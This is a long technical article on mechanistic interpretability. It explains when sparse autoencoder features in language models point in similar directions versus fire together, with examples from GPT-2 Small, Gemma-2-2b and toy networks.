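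### Circles and maps from word counts

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) go further and calculate which shapes the counts should produce. They start from a table that scores how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance. These scores are close to PMI values. Linear algebra breaks this table into patterns called eigenvectors, each with one value per word. Some patterns account for much more of the table than others, and a word's $d$-dimensional vector consists approximately of its values in the $d$ strongest patterns.

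The months have a helpful symmetry, because how often two of them occur together depends mainly on the number of months between them. The patterns of a table with this symmetry are waves. The slowest waves rise and fall once a year, and they come as a cosine and a sine of equal strength. Month $t$, at angle $\theta_t = 2\pi t/12$, then has the coordinates

$$\big(a_1\cos\theta_t,\; a_1\sin\theta_t,\; a_2\cos 2\theta_t,\; a_2\sin 2\theta_t,\; \dots\big)$$

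The first two coordinates trace a circle. The rest are faster waves that add ripples to it, and these waves are weaker when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with time. Years in history don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. For places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, so weighted sums of the coordinates can recover latitude and longitude.

These predictions closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gemma-2-2b's internal activations for calendar months and years. The slow patterns for the 48 contiguous US states appeared in both, and in EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns whole texts into vectors. Some of Gemma's structure came from how it splits text into tokens. Each digit is a separate token, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. The strongest pattern for the states separated names by their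 number of tokens, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

The curve formed by the word vectors for years also has kinks at the two world wars. The many articles about those wars slightly disturb the pattern in which the co-occurrence of two years depends only on the time between them.

Karkada and colleagues also separated the effect of words appearing together from the effect of their appearing with the same other words. They changed the co-occurrence table so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance, then computed new 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the researchers left out "May" when finding the circle because it is also a verb. The similarities between the month vectors were also close to the original co-occurrence scores, which the change had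 erased.

The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the other rows of the table still contain information about the time of year. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover their order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The strength of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, but the change affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so its effect shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

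The limited number of dimensions matters here too. In the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the altered entries, and the circle would be lost. Vectors with far fewer dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, one of which is the season.

The same could happen with features. Two features might point in similar directions because both fire alongside the same seasonal features, and they would still do so in a corpus where the two never fired together. However, the researchers altered a table of counts for word vectors rather than retraining a language model on altered text.

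### Trees from word counts

Categories such as plants and animals form a tree instead of a line or circle. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) measures distances between words in WordNet, a database that links each concept to a more general one, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". On average, co-occurrence scores fall steadily with distance. In a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve falls by about 71% with each step.

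If the scores depend only on distance in the tree, the patterns in the table follow the tree's branches from the top down. The strongest pattern varies only with a word's level in the tree. The next has positive values for animals and negative values for plants, or the reverse. Weaker patterns separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and still weaker ones separate individual kinds.

Nava and Wyart tested this on many sampled 15-word trees. They compared the predicted patterns with those in word vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Both matched the predictions much better than they did with the words shuffled. The test included only words that are single tokens in Gemma and unambiguous within the chosen vocabulary, so it doesn't cover the many words whose meaning depends on context.

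Kiho Park and colleagues had argued that the step from a general concept to a specific one should be perpendicular to the general concept's direction, so that changing a bird into a fish would leave it an animal. Gemma's vectors roughly fit this description, but Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. Co-occurrence could therefore explain the right angles. They may still be useful to the model, but they are not evidence that it learned them for that purpose.

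The ranking of the patterns may also explain why the two maps of Gemma-2-2b agree better about large groups than about single links. Vectors with limited room keep the strong patterns, which separate broad groups, and lose many of the weak ones, which separate closely related items. The directions would then reflect the division between code and English well but the links between particular features poorly. This is an extrapolation, because the theory describes average scores for words and the tests did not include SAE features.

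### From word counts to a language model

A language model gives the same word different activations in different sentences, so counts over a whole corpus can explain only part of its geometry. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, cited here as *Attention Mean Fields* (2026), examines the part that counts can explain.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the paper measures its average effect on each word over a corpus. This effect correlates strongly with how often words occur together. It also accounts for much of how a word's average activation changes from layer to layer, and for the path a model follows early in training.

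This suggests how co-occurrence could influence feature directions in a real model. If attention adds information from the words that usually come before "coffee", the average activation for "coffee" will carry some information about those words. But a feature often fires because of something particular to one passage, which an average over all passages leaves out.

Shared next words are another possible explanation. If two contexts often have the same continuations, the model can use similar activations to predict what follows each. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out a problem with this explanation in *Structure Before Collapse*. Long contexts almost never repeat, so training usually pairs each one with a single next word, and few contexts share continuations directly.

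One experiment used an artificial language to test whether related contexts would get similar activations. Each of its 800 examples combined an arbitrary number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The correct answer was one of eight labels, and training treated labels such as "red circle" and "red square" as entirely separate. Even so, examples that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations early in training. This similarity may have come from individual words, since "dark red" came before four different labels.

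With more training, this structure faded, and the activations moved towards having all eight labels equally far apart, especially in the larger models. The examples had not changed, so "dark red" still came before the same four labels as often as at the start.

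## When do features fire together but point in different directions?

Features can fire together and still point in different directions when they describe different aspects of the same text. A passenger's complaint might activate features for train travel, the past tense and an angry tone, whose directions are all perpendicular to each other. The same can happen with a general feature and a specific one ("food" and "potatoes"), or a base feature and a modifier ("shovel" and "yellow"). A link in a co-activation graph shows that two features occur in the same contexts, but any of these relationships, or several others, could explain it.

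### Why separate parts get separate directions

Perpendicular directions let a model change one part of a description without disturbing the others. Suppose a "train travel" feature fires at 3 and an "anger" feature fires at 2. If their directions are perpendicular, the activation vector extends 3 units along the train direction, no matter how strongly the anger feature fires. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the vector extends 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 units, and the text seems to be more about trains as the anger feature fires more strongly.

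This matters only for features that fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues write out the average squared length of everything the features add to a reconstruction:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]+2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\cos(i,j)$$

Each pair contributes its co-activation multiplied by its cosine. This term is zero if the two features never fire together or if they are perpendicular. If a network's computation depends on the exact strength of both features, making them perpendicular therefore helps most when they often fire together, which fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

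Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether small transformers represent independent processes separately. Each token in their artificial data stood for a combination of five hidden symbols, each produced by a different process. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, although the model had 120 available. The model represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces, even though all five were present on every token.

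The transformers also separated the parts when each process depended on the ones before it, so two parts can be statistically linked without their directions overlapping. Within a single part, contexts that led to similar predictions had overlapping activations. If a language model works the same way, "angry" and "irritated" might overlap as two values of tone, while tone and topic stay perpendicular.

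In the simulations of *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), concepts tended to get nearly perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions, whether or not the concepts depended on one another. The paper warns that its conditions for right angles can fail in real language models. With fewer dimensions, as in the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, concepts that occur together can get overlapping directions.

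The parts also have to occur separately sometimes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person could use one word for the pair until they had to describe a tree on its own. Similarly, an SAE would likely merge the two into one feature if they always appeared together.

### A general feature and a specific one

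*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors for a general concept and a more specific one, such as "mammal" and "dog", so such vectors are not perpendicular by default. The *difference* between the two vectors, which represents what sets dogs apart from other mammals, is perpendicular to the "mammal" vector and, at a cosine of 0.72, almost as long. Kiho Park and colleagues argued for this right angle, and Nava and Wyart reproduced it from word counts alone.

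These measurements concern vectors for whole concepts, and an SAE can divide a concept between its features in more than one way. Let $a$ be the direction for food and $b$ a perpendicular direction for what sets potatoes apart from other food. If food has strength $f$ in a text and potatoes have strength $g$, then for any number $\lambda$

$$f a+g b=(f+\lambda g)\,a+g\,(b-\lambda a)$$

Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the directions of such features are not unique, even when their firing patterns are. The table applies the identity to a text with $f=2$ and $g=1$, after scaling each direction to length 1.

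| $\lambda$ | "Food" fires at | "Potatoes" points along | "Potatoes" fires at | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| -1 | 1 | $a+b$ | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | $b-a$ | 1.41 | -0.71 |

All three versions reconstruct the text perfectly. Because food is always stronger than potatoes here, both features also fire on the same texts in every version. A yes-or-no co-activation graph would be identical for all three, but the geometric map would show unrelated features, neighbours or near-opposites, depending on the version. The usual penalty on total activation is lowest for the version with a cosine of 0.71. An SAE that only limits how many features fire does not favour any of the three.

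Peng and colleagues looked for pairs like this in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on text embeddings. In the largest SAE for Google's gemini-embedding-2, they found 114,762 pairs in which the general feature fired on at least 70% of the texts where the specific one fired, and the specific one fired on at most half of the texts where the general one fired. One chain of these pairs ran from food to potatoes to hash browns. They found the pairs from firing patterns alone, so the count doesn't show how many are perpendicular.

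They did measure cosines for features that detect the first letters of a word, such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine fell from 0.144 in an SAE with about 32,000 features to 0.008 in the largest. They attribute this to smaller SAEs mixing the general direction for words starting with "a" into the direction for each specific prefix. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the "ab" direction contained 0.36 of the general direction and the "ap" direction contained 0.34, enough to give them a cosine of about 0.12. Most of the measured pairs are features for two specific prefixes, so this is only indirect evidence about general and specific features. But it shows that the angle between related features can depend on the size of the SAE.

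### Features that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied what co-activation links between features mean in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They compared seven SAEs, with 768 to 49,152 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and also studied layer 0 of that model and four layers of Gemma-2-2b. They counted co-activations by token, so linked features describe the same token. Their Jaccard similarity cutoff kept each connected group to at most 200 features.

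To interpret a group, they collected text that activated it, recorded how strongly each of its features fired, and plotted these activations along their principal components.

The researchers describe the many features left without links as independent. In wider SAEs, pairs of features fired together less often, and fewer pairs did so more than expected by chance. The groups were also smaller, and a smaller share of features belonged to one, though this share eventually levelled off.

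Some of this decline is arithmetic. In GPT-2 Small, the number of features active on a token levelled off at about 30, which makes 435 pairs. Doubling the number of features in the SAE roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, but only about 435 still fire together on each token, so the average pair fires together less often. The cap of 200 is also not comparable across SAEs, since it is 26% of the features in the smallest and 0.4% in the largest. The fall in pairs that fire together more often than chance is better evidence that features in wide SAEs fire more independently.

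### How "some of" and "all of" make "most of"

One group of features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. The group has one central feature, the hub, linked to several others, the spokes. The hub fires in every case, and which spokes fire with it depends on the quantity.

| Active along with the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| No strong spoke | "one of our most popular packages" |
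| "one of n" | "one of five members" |
| "some of" | "some of the youngsters" |
| "all of" | "all of them" |
| "one of n" and "all of" | "each of", "both of" |
| "some of" and "all of" | "most of" |

The relative strength of the spokes also affects the meaning. The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature fires more strongly than the "all of" feature, and "almost all of" when "all of" is stronger. A few features can therefore cover a range of quantities, and their individual meanings are enough to predict roughly what a mixture will mean.

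The hub is harder to interpret. By itself it seems to mean "one of", but it also fires on "all of them", where that meaning would be wrong. It may stand for something broader, such as a quantity taken from a group, with the spokes indicating how much of the group.

The mixing also depends on the SAE. The SAE in the table had about 80 active features per token. Clarke and colleagues found a similar group in a sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 per token, but its quantities were more distinct and its features mixed less. The language model was the same, so at least some of the composition comes from how the SAE divides up the model's activity.

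### A feature that looked like a second "Tuesday"

The weekday group in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small can distinguish 14 tokens with eight features: seven spokes, one for each day, and a hub that marks a missing space. GPT-2 has one token for "Friday" with a space before it and another for "Friday" without one, such as at the start of a line. On the token with a space, the Friday feature fires without the hub. On the token without a space, the two fire about equally strongly.

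On its own, the hub looked like a second feature for Tuesday. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most and checking which tokens its decoder direction promotes, and both methods pointed to Tuesday. But a list of the strongest examples omits text where the feature fires more weakly, and a missing space is easy to overlook when every example is the same word. The researchers recognized the hub's role only when they compared its activity across all seven days, with and without the space.

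The month features form a similar group, whose hub also marks a missing space. The SAE has a feature for May, but it isn't linked to the group. Other hubs in the same layer seem to distinguish "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", and words like "German" from their plurals.

These results don't establish that the hubs are perpendicular to their spokes, because Clarke and colleagues reported no cosines within the "of" group or the weekday group. The only cosines they reported compare features with a direction trained to detect number words. The weekday hub may well be fairly close to the Tuesday feature, because both promote the same word. If so, the two would be linked on both maps.

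The plots of these groups can't settle the question either, because they don't use the decoder directions. They show the weekdays as a ring in the right order, but each point records only how strongly the features fired, and every feature gets its own axis, as if all the features were perpendicular.

### When more than one meaning is possible

Features can also fire together because a word has several possible meanings. A group of five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires mostly on the word "how". One responds to questions ("How did you guys meet?"), one to degree ("how difficult this issue is") and two to manner ("how doctors can ethically use"). The features for one meaning dominate when the meaning is clear, but activation is spread across several features when it is less clear, as in "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement.

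Clarke and colleagues suggest that this division may represent the model's uncertainty. This is plausible because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so these features fire on "how" before the model has processed the words that would settle the meaning. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether the model's predictions become less certain when more of the features are active.

A group of features in Gemma-2-2b fires on possessive endings. One feature responds to owners that are things ("the lattice's threshold"), one to named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and one to people in a generic role ("the sellers' promise"). As examples move from one type of owner to another, the feature for the first type weakens and the feature for the second strengthens. One explanation is that the owner's type is ambiguous, but some owners may fall between types, as a company might fall between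 a group of people and a thing.

The activations look much the same in the "of" group, where "some of" gives way to "all of" as the quantity grows. But "most of" unambiguously names a quantity between the two. Two features that share their activation can therefore represent either an intermediate value or two competing interpretations, and we have to read the text to tell which.

The researchers are cautious about generalising from these examples. They looked for interpretable groups among the Gemma groups of five to seven features but did not search exhaustively, so the examples don't show how common composition or ambiguity is. Groups in Gemma-2-2b were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small. Most features still made sense individually, even inside a group.

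They also expect the two kinds of group to change differently as SAEs grow. A small SAE may have to combine "red" and "circle" features, while a larger one can have a single "red circle" feature, so composition may become rarer. Groups based on ambiguity might grow as the SAE acquires features for more shades of meaning. No one has tested either prediction directly yet.

### What a link does not settle

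Features can also be linked because they share a topic or a common cause, such as a type of document that activates both. This is more likely when co-activation is counted over windows longer than the single tokens that Clarke and colleagues used. The table gives a possible test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | A weekday and the missing-space hub | Does the hub add the same property to every weekday? |
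| Ambiguity | Two meanings of "how" | Does one feature fall silent when the earlier text makes the meaning clear? |
| Shared topic | "Inner conflict" and "a therapy session" | Does the link weaken when all the text is about therapy? |
| Common cause | Citations and statistical significance | Does the link disappear once a "scientific papers" feature is taken into account? |

The shape of a group hints at why its features fire together. A modifier that applies to many words should form a hub, while competing meanings of one word should be linked directly to each other. But a feature that fires very often can also look like a hub, especially if the score measures only how much of the rarer feature's activity the frequent one covers.

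Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that a common rule for finding general and specific features can produce false pairs. The rule counts one feature as the parent of another if it fires nearly every time the other does. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, a feature with no clear meaning was active on 20% of tokens and qualified as the parent of most of the specific features they could interpret. In another SAE, a feature for words like "today" and "morning" qualified as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", but the rule counted any activation above zero. A higher cutoff would have removed this false link, but might not have removed the links to the feature active on 20% of tokens.

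Cao and colleagues solved the problem by adding information about directions. They trained a simple classifier to detect where the specific feature fires and treated the classifier's direction as the true direction of the concept. They then required both features' decoder directions to point towards it. The political feature failed this test, while two narrower time features passed.

The test doesn't require the general and specific features to be close to each other. In the version of the potato example where their cosine is 0, the text lies along $2a+b$. The "food" direction has a cosine of 0.89 with that vector and the "potatoes" direction has a cosine of 0.45, so both point partly towards the concept even though they are perpendicular. The direction of the text they represent together can therefore show a relation that the cosine between them doesn't.

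A missing link can also be misleading. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether adding an adjective keeps the features of the original noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the "shovel" features should stay active when the "yellow" features are added. SAEs trained on artificial data could do this if they had enough features. For real language models, the paper compared the features active on each of 200 nouns before and after adding up to five adjectives.

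The active features changed far more than people's judgements of the meaning did, and some of the noun's original features stopped firing. Bolik and colleagues conclude that features in real models don't simply add up. If a "shovel" feature stops firing in "yellow shovel", a co-activation graph that counts by token may show no link between "shovel" and "yellow", even though the phrase combines the two ideas.

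Even a real link between two features doesn't show what they produce together. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, points out that "fire" may often occur with both "hearth" and "forest", but that it suggests comfort with "hearth" and an emergency with "forest". A co-activation graph could give both links the same weight.

To capture such combinations, Claflin trained a second network to predict what an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B had missed in its reconstruction. The network could use each active feature separately and also the products of features that were active together. In this SAE, it reduced the error by about 23%, but only 4.5% of that correction came from the products. Combinations may still matter for meaning, since a small change to the reconstruction could distinguish a cosy fire from a dangerous one.

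## When do features point the same way but seldom fire together?

Features that represent alternatives, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", can point the same way but seldom fire together. A model can use the two words in much the same way, so their directions may be similar, but no single token is both. The same applies to positions on a scale. Nearby latitudes can have similar representations, but a city has only one latitude. Features with opposite directions also tend not to fire together, although most geometric maps place them far apart.

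### Alternatives for the same slot

Any weekday can complete the sentence "The shop is closed on ...", and the text that follows will be much the same. A model can therefore reuse part of its computation if the seven weekday directions share a component that stands for "weekday". If each direction has a cosine of $c$ with that component, and the remainders are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between any two weekday directions is $c^2$. For example, if $c$ is 0.8, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" directions have a cosine of 0.64, even though the two features never fire on the same token.

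Recounting co-activations over a longer window helps separate alternatives within one topic from features that share content across different topics. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" often fire together once the window is a paragraph, whereas features for "inner conflict" and "two laws that contradict each other" would rarely fire together even if the window were a whole document.

### How features with similar directions fire separately

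When "Monday" fires at strength 5, the activation vector also extends 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 units along the "Tuesday" direction. A "Tuesday" feature that simply measured this length might fire by mistake. The encoder can prevent this by subtracting the overlap:

$$w_T = d_T - 0.64\,d_M, \qquad w_T\cdot d_M = 0, \qquad w_T\cdot d_T = 1 - 0.64^2 \approx 0.59$$

Here $d_M$ and $d_T$ are the decoder directions for the two days, and $w_T$ is the encoder vector for "Tuesday". The feature no longer responds to "Monday" but still responds to "Tuesday" at 59% of the original strength, which the encoder can scale back up.

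*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the encoder and the selection rule determine whether a feature fires, not the decoder direction. Under TopK, a common selection rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest activations, a feature can have the right decoder direction and still almost never fire, because other features usually have stronger activations. Two features with similar decoder directions that never fire together could therefore be real alternatives, or one of them could simply fire very rarely. Checking how often each one fires usually shows which is the case.

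Features with such similar directions may stay separate during training. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when no small change to a set of features would improve it, for an idealised SAE without the limits of a real encoder. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can remain separate at any angle if each applies less than half of the time. Weekday words are rare enough to meet this condition easily. Merging is more likely when two features with similar directions are never both off, because a single feature could then represent most of what the two represent.

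### What a parent feature takes from its children

Siblings, meaning specific features in the same category, may not have similar directions if the SAE also has a feature for the category itself. If a "weekday" feature fires alongside "Monday" and supplies the component the weekdays share, the "Monday" direction only needs to contain what is specific to Monday. If no such feature fires, each day's direction has to include the shared component, so the siblings' directions are similar.

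The size of the effect follows from the $c^2$ rule. *Displacement Geometry* found an average cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors for general and specific concepts, which would give two otherwise unrelated siblings a cosine of 0.52. In the Tree SAE that Cao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, the cosine between parent and child features was about 0.044 in magnitude, which would contribute 0.002 to the cosine between siblings. The parent-child cosine in an ordinary TopK SAE was 0.060 in magnitude, among pairs where the child never fired without the parent.

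Two siblings with an active parent could therefore fail to be neighbours on either map, even though their meanings are closely related. If two siblings are geometric neighbours, the SAE may have split a category without keeping a general feature for it, or the general feature may have stopped firing on the cases the siblings cover.

### How often siblings fire together

For each "feature family", *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* divides the average co-occurrence between the parent and its children by the average co-occurrence among the children. The table gives the median ratio for SAEs trained on abstracts from two fields.

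| Features in the SAE | Astronomy | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 6,144 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 9,216 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

In astronomy abstracts, child features fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as they fired with each other. The pattern is much weaker in computer science, where child features in the largest SAE fired with each other almost as often as with their parent.

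Even a ratio of 11 doesn't show that siblings exclude each other. Suppose a parent fires on 1,000 abstracts and each child fires on 100 of these, independently of the other children. Each child then shares 100 abstracts with the parent and about 10 with each sibling, so the ratio is about 10 without any exclusion. Evidence of exclusion would be that, within the parent's abstracts, siblings fire together less often than they would if they fired independently.

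These were ordinary TopK SAEs, so their design did not impose a hierarchy. But the method for finding families favours the pattern, because it keeps only the strongest links that form no loop. If two children were linked more strongly to each other than to the parent, the method would tend to connect them directly instead of making them siblings.

In the Tree SAE, features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that the children cover different cases of the parent. By design, a child can fire only when its parent does. Siblings can fire together, but they have little opportunity to do so. At the sparsest setting of the two-layer version, only about 6 of the 18,432 features in the second layer fire on a token, so some of the low rate may come from sparsity alone.

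*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on representations of images. In the ordinary TopK SAE, siblings (features with the same parent) tended to respond to similar images, although nothing in its design encouraged this. The children were often inactive when their parent was active, so two siblings would have had few chances to fire together.

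Two of the other designs shape co-activation directly:

- **Matching Pursuit SAEs** choose one feature, subtract its contribution, and look for another feature to explain what remains. Once "Monday" has accounted for its part of the vector, a feature with a similar direction has little left to explain. On images represented by the model CLIP, this design produced so little co-activation between related features that the researchers' method found no hierarchy at all.
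- **H-SAEs** build in a fixed hierarchy, so parents and children fire together consistently. But the children were usually no more specific than their parents, so the links did not amount to a meaningful hierarchy.

For a Matching Pursuit SAE, then, a missing link between geometric neighbours is weak evidence that their concepts exclude each other in the data.

Grandien and colleagues also found sibling features that share a word rather than a category. In one SAE for CLIP, a general "pool" feature had child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A photograph will seldom show both a swimming pool and a billiard table. The researchers attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on images paired with text, where the word "pool" describes both.

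None of these measurements combines sibling co-activation with the cosines between siblings' decoder directions, and even both together would not be enough to identify alternatives. Zhang and Wang regard two features with similar decoders as redundant even if their encoders differ. That would be right for two features that detect "Monday", one in emails and the other in novels. It would be wrong for "Monday" and "Tuesday" features, because replacing one day with the other changes what the text means. The cosine and firing counts can look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the text to tell them apart.

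### The number word outside its group

Clarke and colleagues found a feature that seemed to belong to a group judging by its direction, but not by when it fired. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, one co-activation group fires on the number words from "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits such as "2".

To look for missing members of the group, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights form a direction in activation space, to detect the words from "one" to "ten". They then ranked the SAE's features by their cosine similarity with this direction. Members of the group appeared in the top ten, but the best match was feature 9869, which is outside the group. It fires most strongly on "one" and hardly ever fires with the other number features.

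The features for "one" and "two" fire separately, as expected, because a token cannot be both words. More surprisingly, the features for the other number words fire on the same tokens as one another. The activations of two of these features track the size of the number, so the group may work partly as a scale instead of having one feature for each word.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that their grouping method had correctly left out the "one" feature, because its co-occurrence with the others was low. They suggest that feature absorption may be the reason, with the features for the other numbers somehow sharing properties that the feature for "one" lacks. They note that absorption is more common in SAEs that use JumpReLU, as these Gemma SAEs do. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

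To find out whether the SAE or the language model is the cause, they propose training other types of SAE on the same models and repeating the analysis on another model, such as Llama 3.1 8B. If "one" joined the group in a different type of SAE for Gemma, that would suggest that the SAE is the cause. If "one" stayed outside the group in every type, the model might represent it differently, perhaps because the word also appears in phrases like "no one" and "one should". The isolated "May" feature in GPT-2 Small could have a similar explanation, since "may" is also a verb.

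The cosines in this case compare each feature with the probe, so they don't establish that "one" is a geometric neighbour of the other number features. Two features can both align with the probe without aligning closely with each other. Computing the cosines between the features themselves would settle this, and it requires only the SAE's weights.

### Shapes without co-activation

A scale can give features an ordered arrangement even when none of its values occur together. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature represents a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the token is "cat", which a linear classifier can recover from the activation vector. A *value-coding* feature represents a quantity $v$, which a weighted sum can recover:

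$$v \approx w\cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If a network represents longitude and latitude in this way, plotting cities along the two directions produces a map. Each city's position depends on its longitude and latitude, so the cities don't need to appear in the same texts.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with two small networks. One learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The other learned which of eight compass directions described the relative position of two cities from the 1,000 most populous in the US. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared at most once in the data, so no two inputs were correlated.

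Both networks still developed ordered geometry. The numbers formed circles when the researchers projected their vectors onto directions for sines and cosines. These quantities are useful for the task because the sine and cosine of a sum can be calculated from those of the two numbers:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates of some cities from their vectors, then tested it on the others. On average, it explained 98% of the variance in the other cities' coordinates ($R^2 = 0.98$). Coordinates make the task easy because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction between them.

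The researchers then removed parts of the vectors to see which parts each network needed. Lower loss and higher accuracy are better.

| Parts of the vectors kept | Cities: loss | Cities: accuracy | Addition: loss | Addition: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0536 | 97.94% | 0.0001 | 100.00% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 0.2879 | 93.16% | 0.1649 | 93.99% |
| Everything except those directions | 6.3943 | 22.43% | 11.7464 | 3.11% |

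Keeping only the value-coding directions removed the information in more than 90% of the dimensions, but both networks still answered about 93% to 94% of test questions correctly. Removing those directions instead made performance collapse. The circle and the map therefore reflect quantities that the networks use, at least in these toy tasks.

An SAE trained on such a network might divide a scale among several features, each covering a short stretch. Features for adjacent stretches would have similar directions, but each city would usually activate only one or two of them. The geometric map would show these features as an ordered line of neighbours, and the co-activation graph would have few links between them.

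One way to test whether co-activation can explain a recognisable shape on a geometric map is to check whether features close together on the shape fire together more often than features far apart on it. They do for the circle of months in Wikipedia text, so co-activation can explain that shape, but it cannot explain the shapes formed by the cities and the numbers.

Karkada and colleagues erased the direct co-occurrence between months from their table of word counts, and the circle remained because other words still followed the seasons. When a shape doesn't match direct co-activation, one should therefore also check whether its neighbouring features fire alongside the *same other features*. If they don't, it becomes more likely that the shape reflects a value the model has learned for its task.

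A match between the two maps is less informative. Neighbouring months occur together in text, but their order is also useful for working with dates, so a model could arrange them in a circle for both reasons.

### Opposite directions

Dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, often come in pairs with a cosine near -1. In most SAEs an activation cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from its middle value, one for each side. Because a token falls on only one side, the two features tend not to fire on the same token.

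*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* looked for such pairs by giving each feature the score

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where $w$ stands for encoder vectors and $d$ for decoder directions. Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern appeared in both Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2, and in SAEs with different activation rules.

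Opposite features can get the same score as near-identical ones, because -0.95 times -0.95 and 0.95 times 0.95 both equal about 0.90. The researchers therefore checked separately for near-identical pairs and found none.

Dorrell's condition leads to the same arrangement in a simple case. Suppose that at any time exactly one of two features is active, and that each is active half of the time and at the same strength. The condition then allows only a cosine of -1 between them.

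Features with opposite directions can track concepts that are not opposites. In one text, one feature of such a pair in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b seemed to track facts about a casino, and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. The active feature often switched when the topic changed.

The researchers tested this by steering the model towards one feature or the other, then using a second language model to judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the result was "unclear" in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs may therefore mark which of the current topics is active, without a fixed meaning of their own.

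Another approach is to let one feature take both positive and negative values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose positive side fired on a passage about Parent Revolution, an education campaign group. Its negative side fired on standard text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch and on product pitches. The paper warns against assuming that the two sides of such features generally have opposite meanings.

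How a geometric map represents these pairs depends on whether it uses signed cosines or their absolute values. The examples in the table are invented.

| Pair | Cosine | Signed map | Absolute map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | 0.64 | Neighbours | Neighbours |
| Two ends of one line | -0.95 | Further apart than unrelated features | Neighbours |
| "Monday" and "closing brackets in Python code" | 0 | Not neighbours | Not neighbours |

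A map based on signed similarity hides the relation between features that point in opposite directions. Taking absolute values reveals the relation but makes opposites look like siblings or duplicates. Using absolute values to find neighbours and colouring each link by its sign would show both that two features are related and whether they are opposites.

A co-activation graph could also show the dense pairs if it kept negative scores. Phi is close to zero for rare features that never fire together, such as the weekdays, but two features that each fire on 40% of tokens and never together have a phi of -0.67, which is easy to detect.

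## How much of the disagreement is made by the sparse autoencoder?

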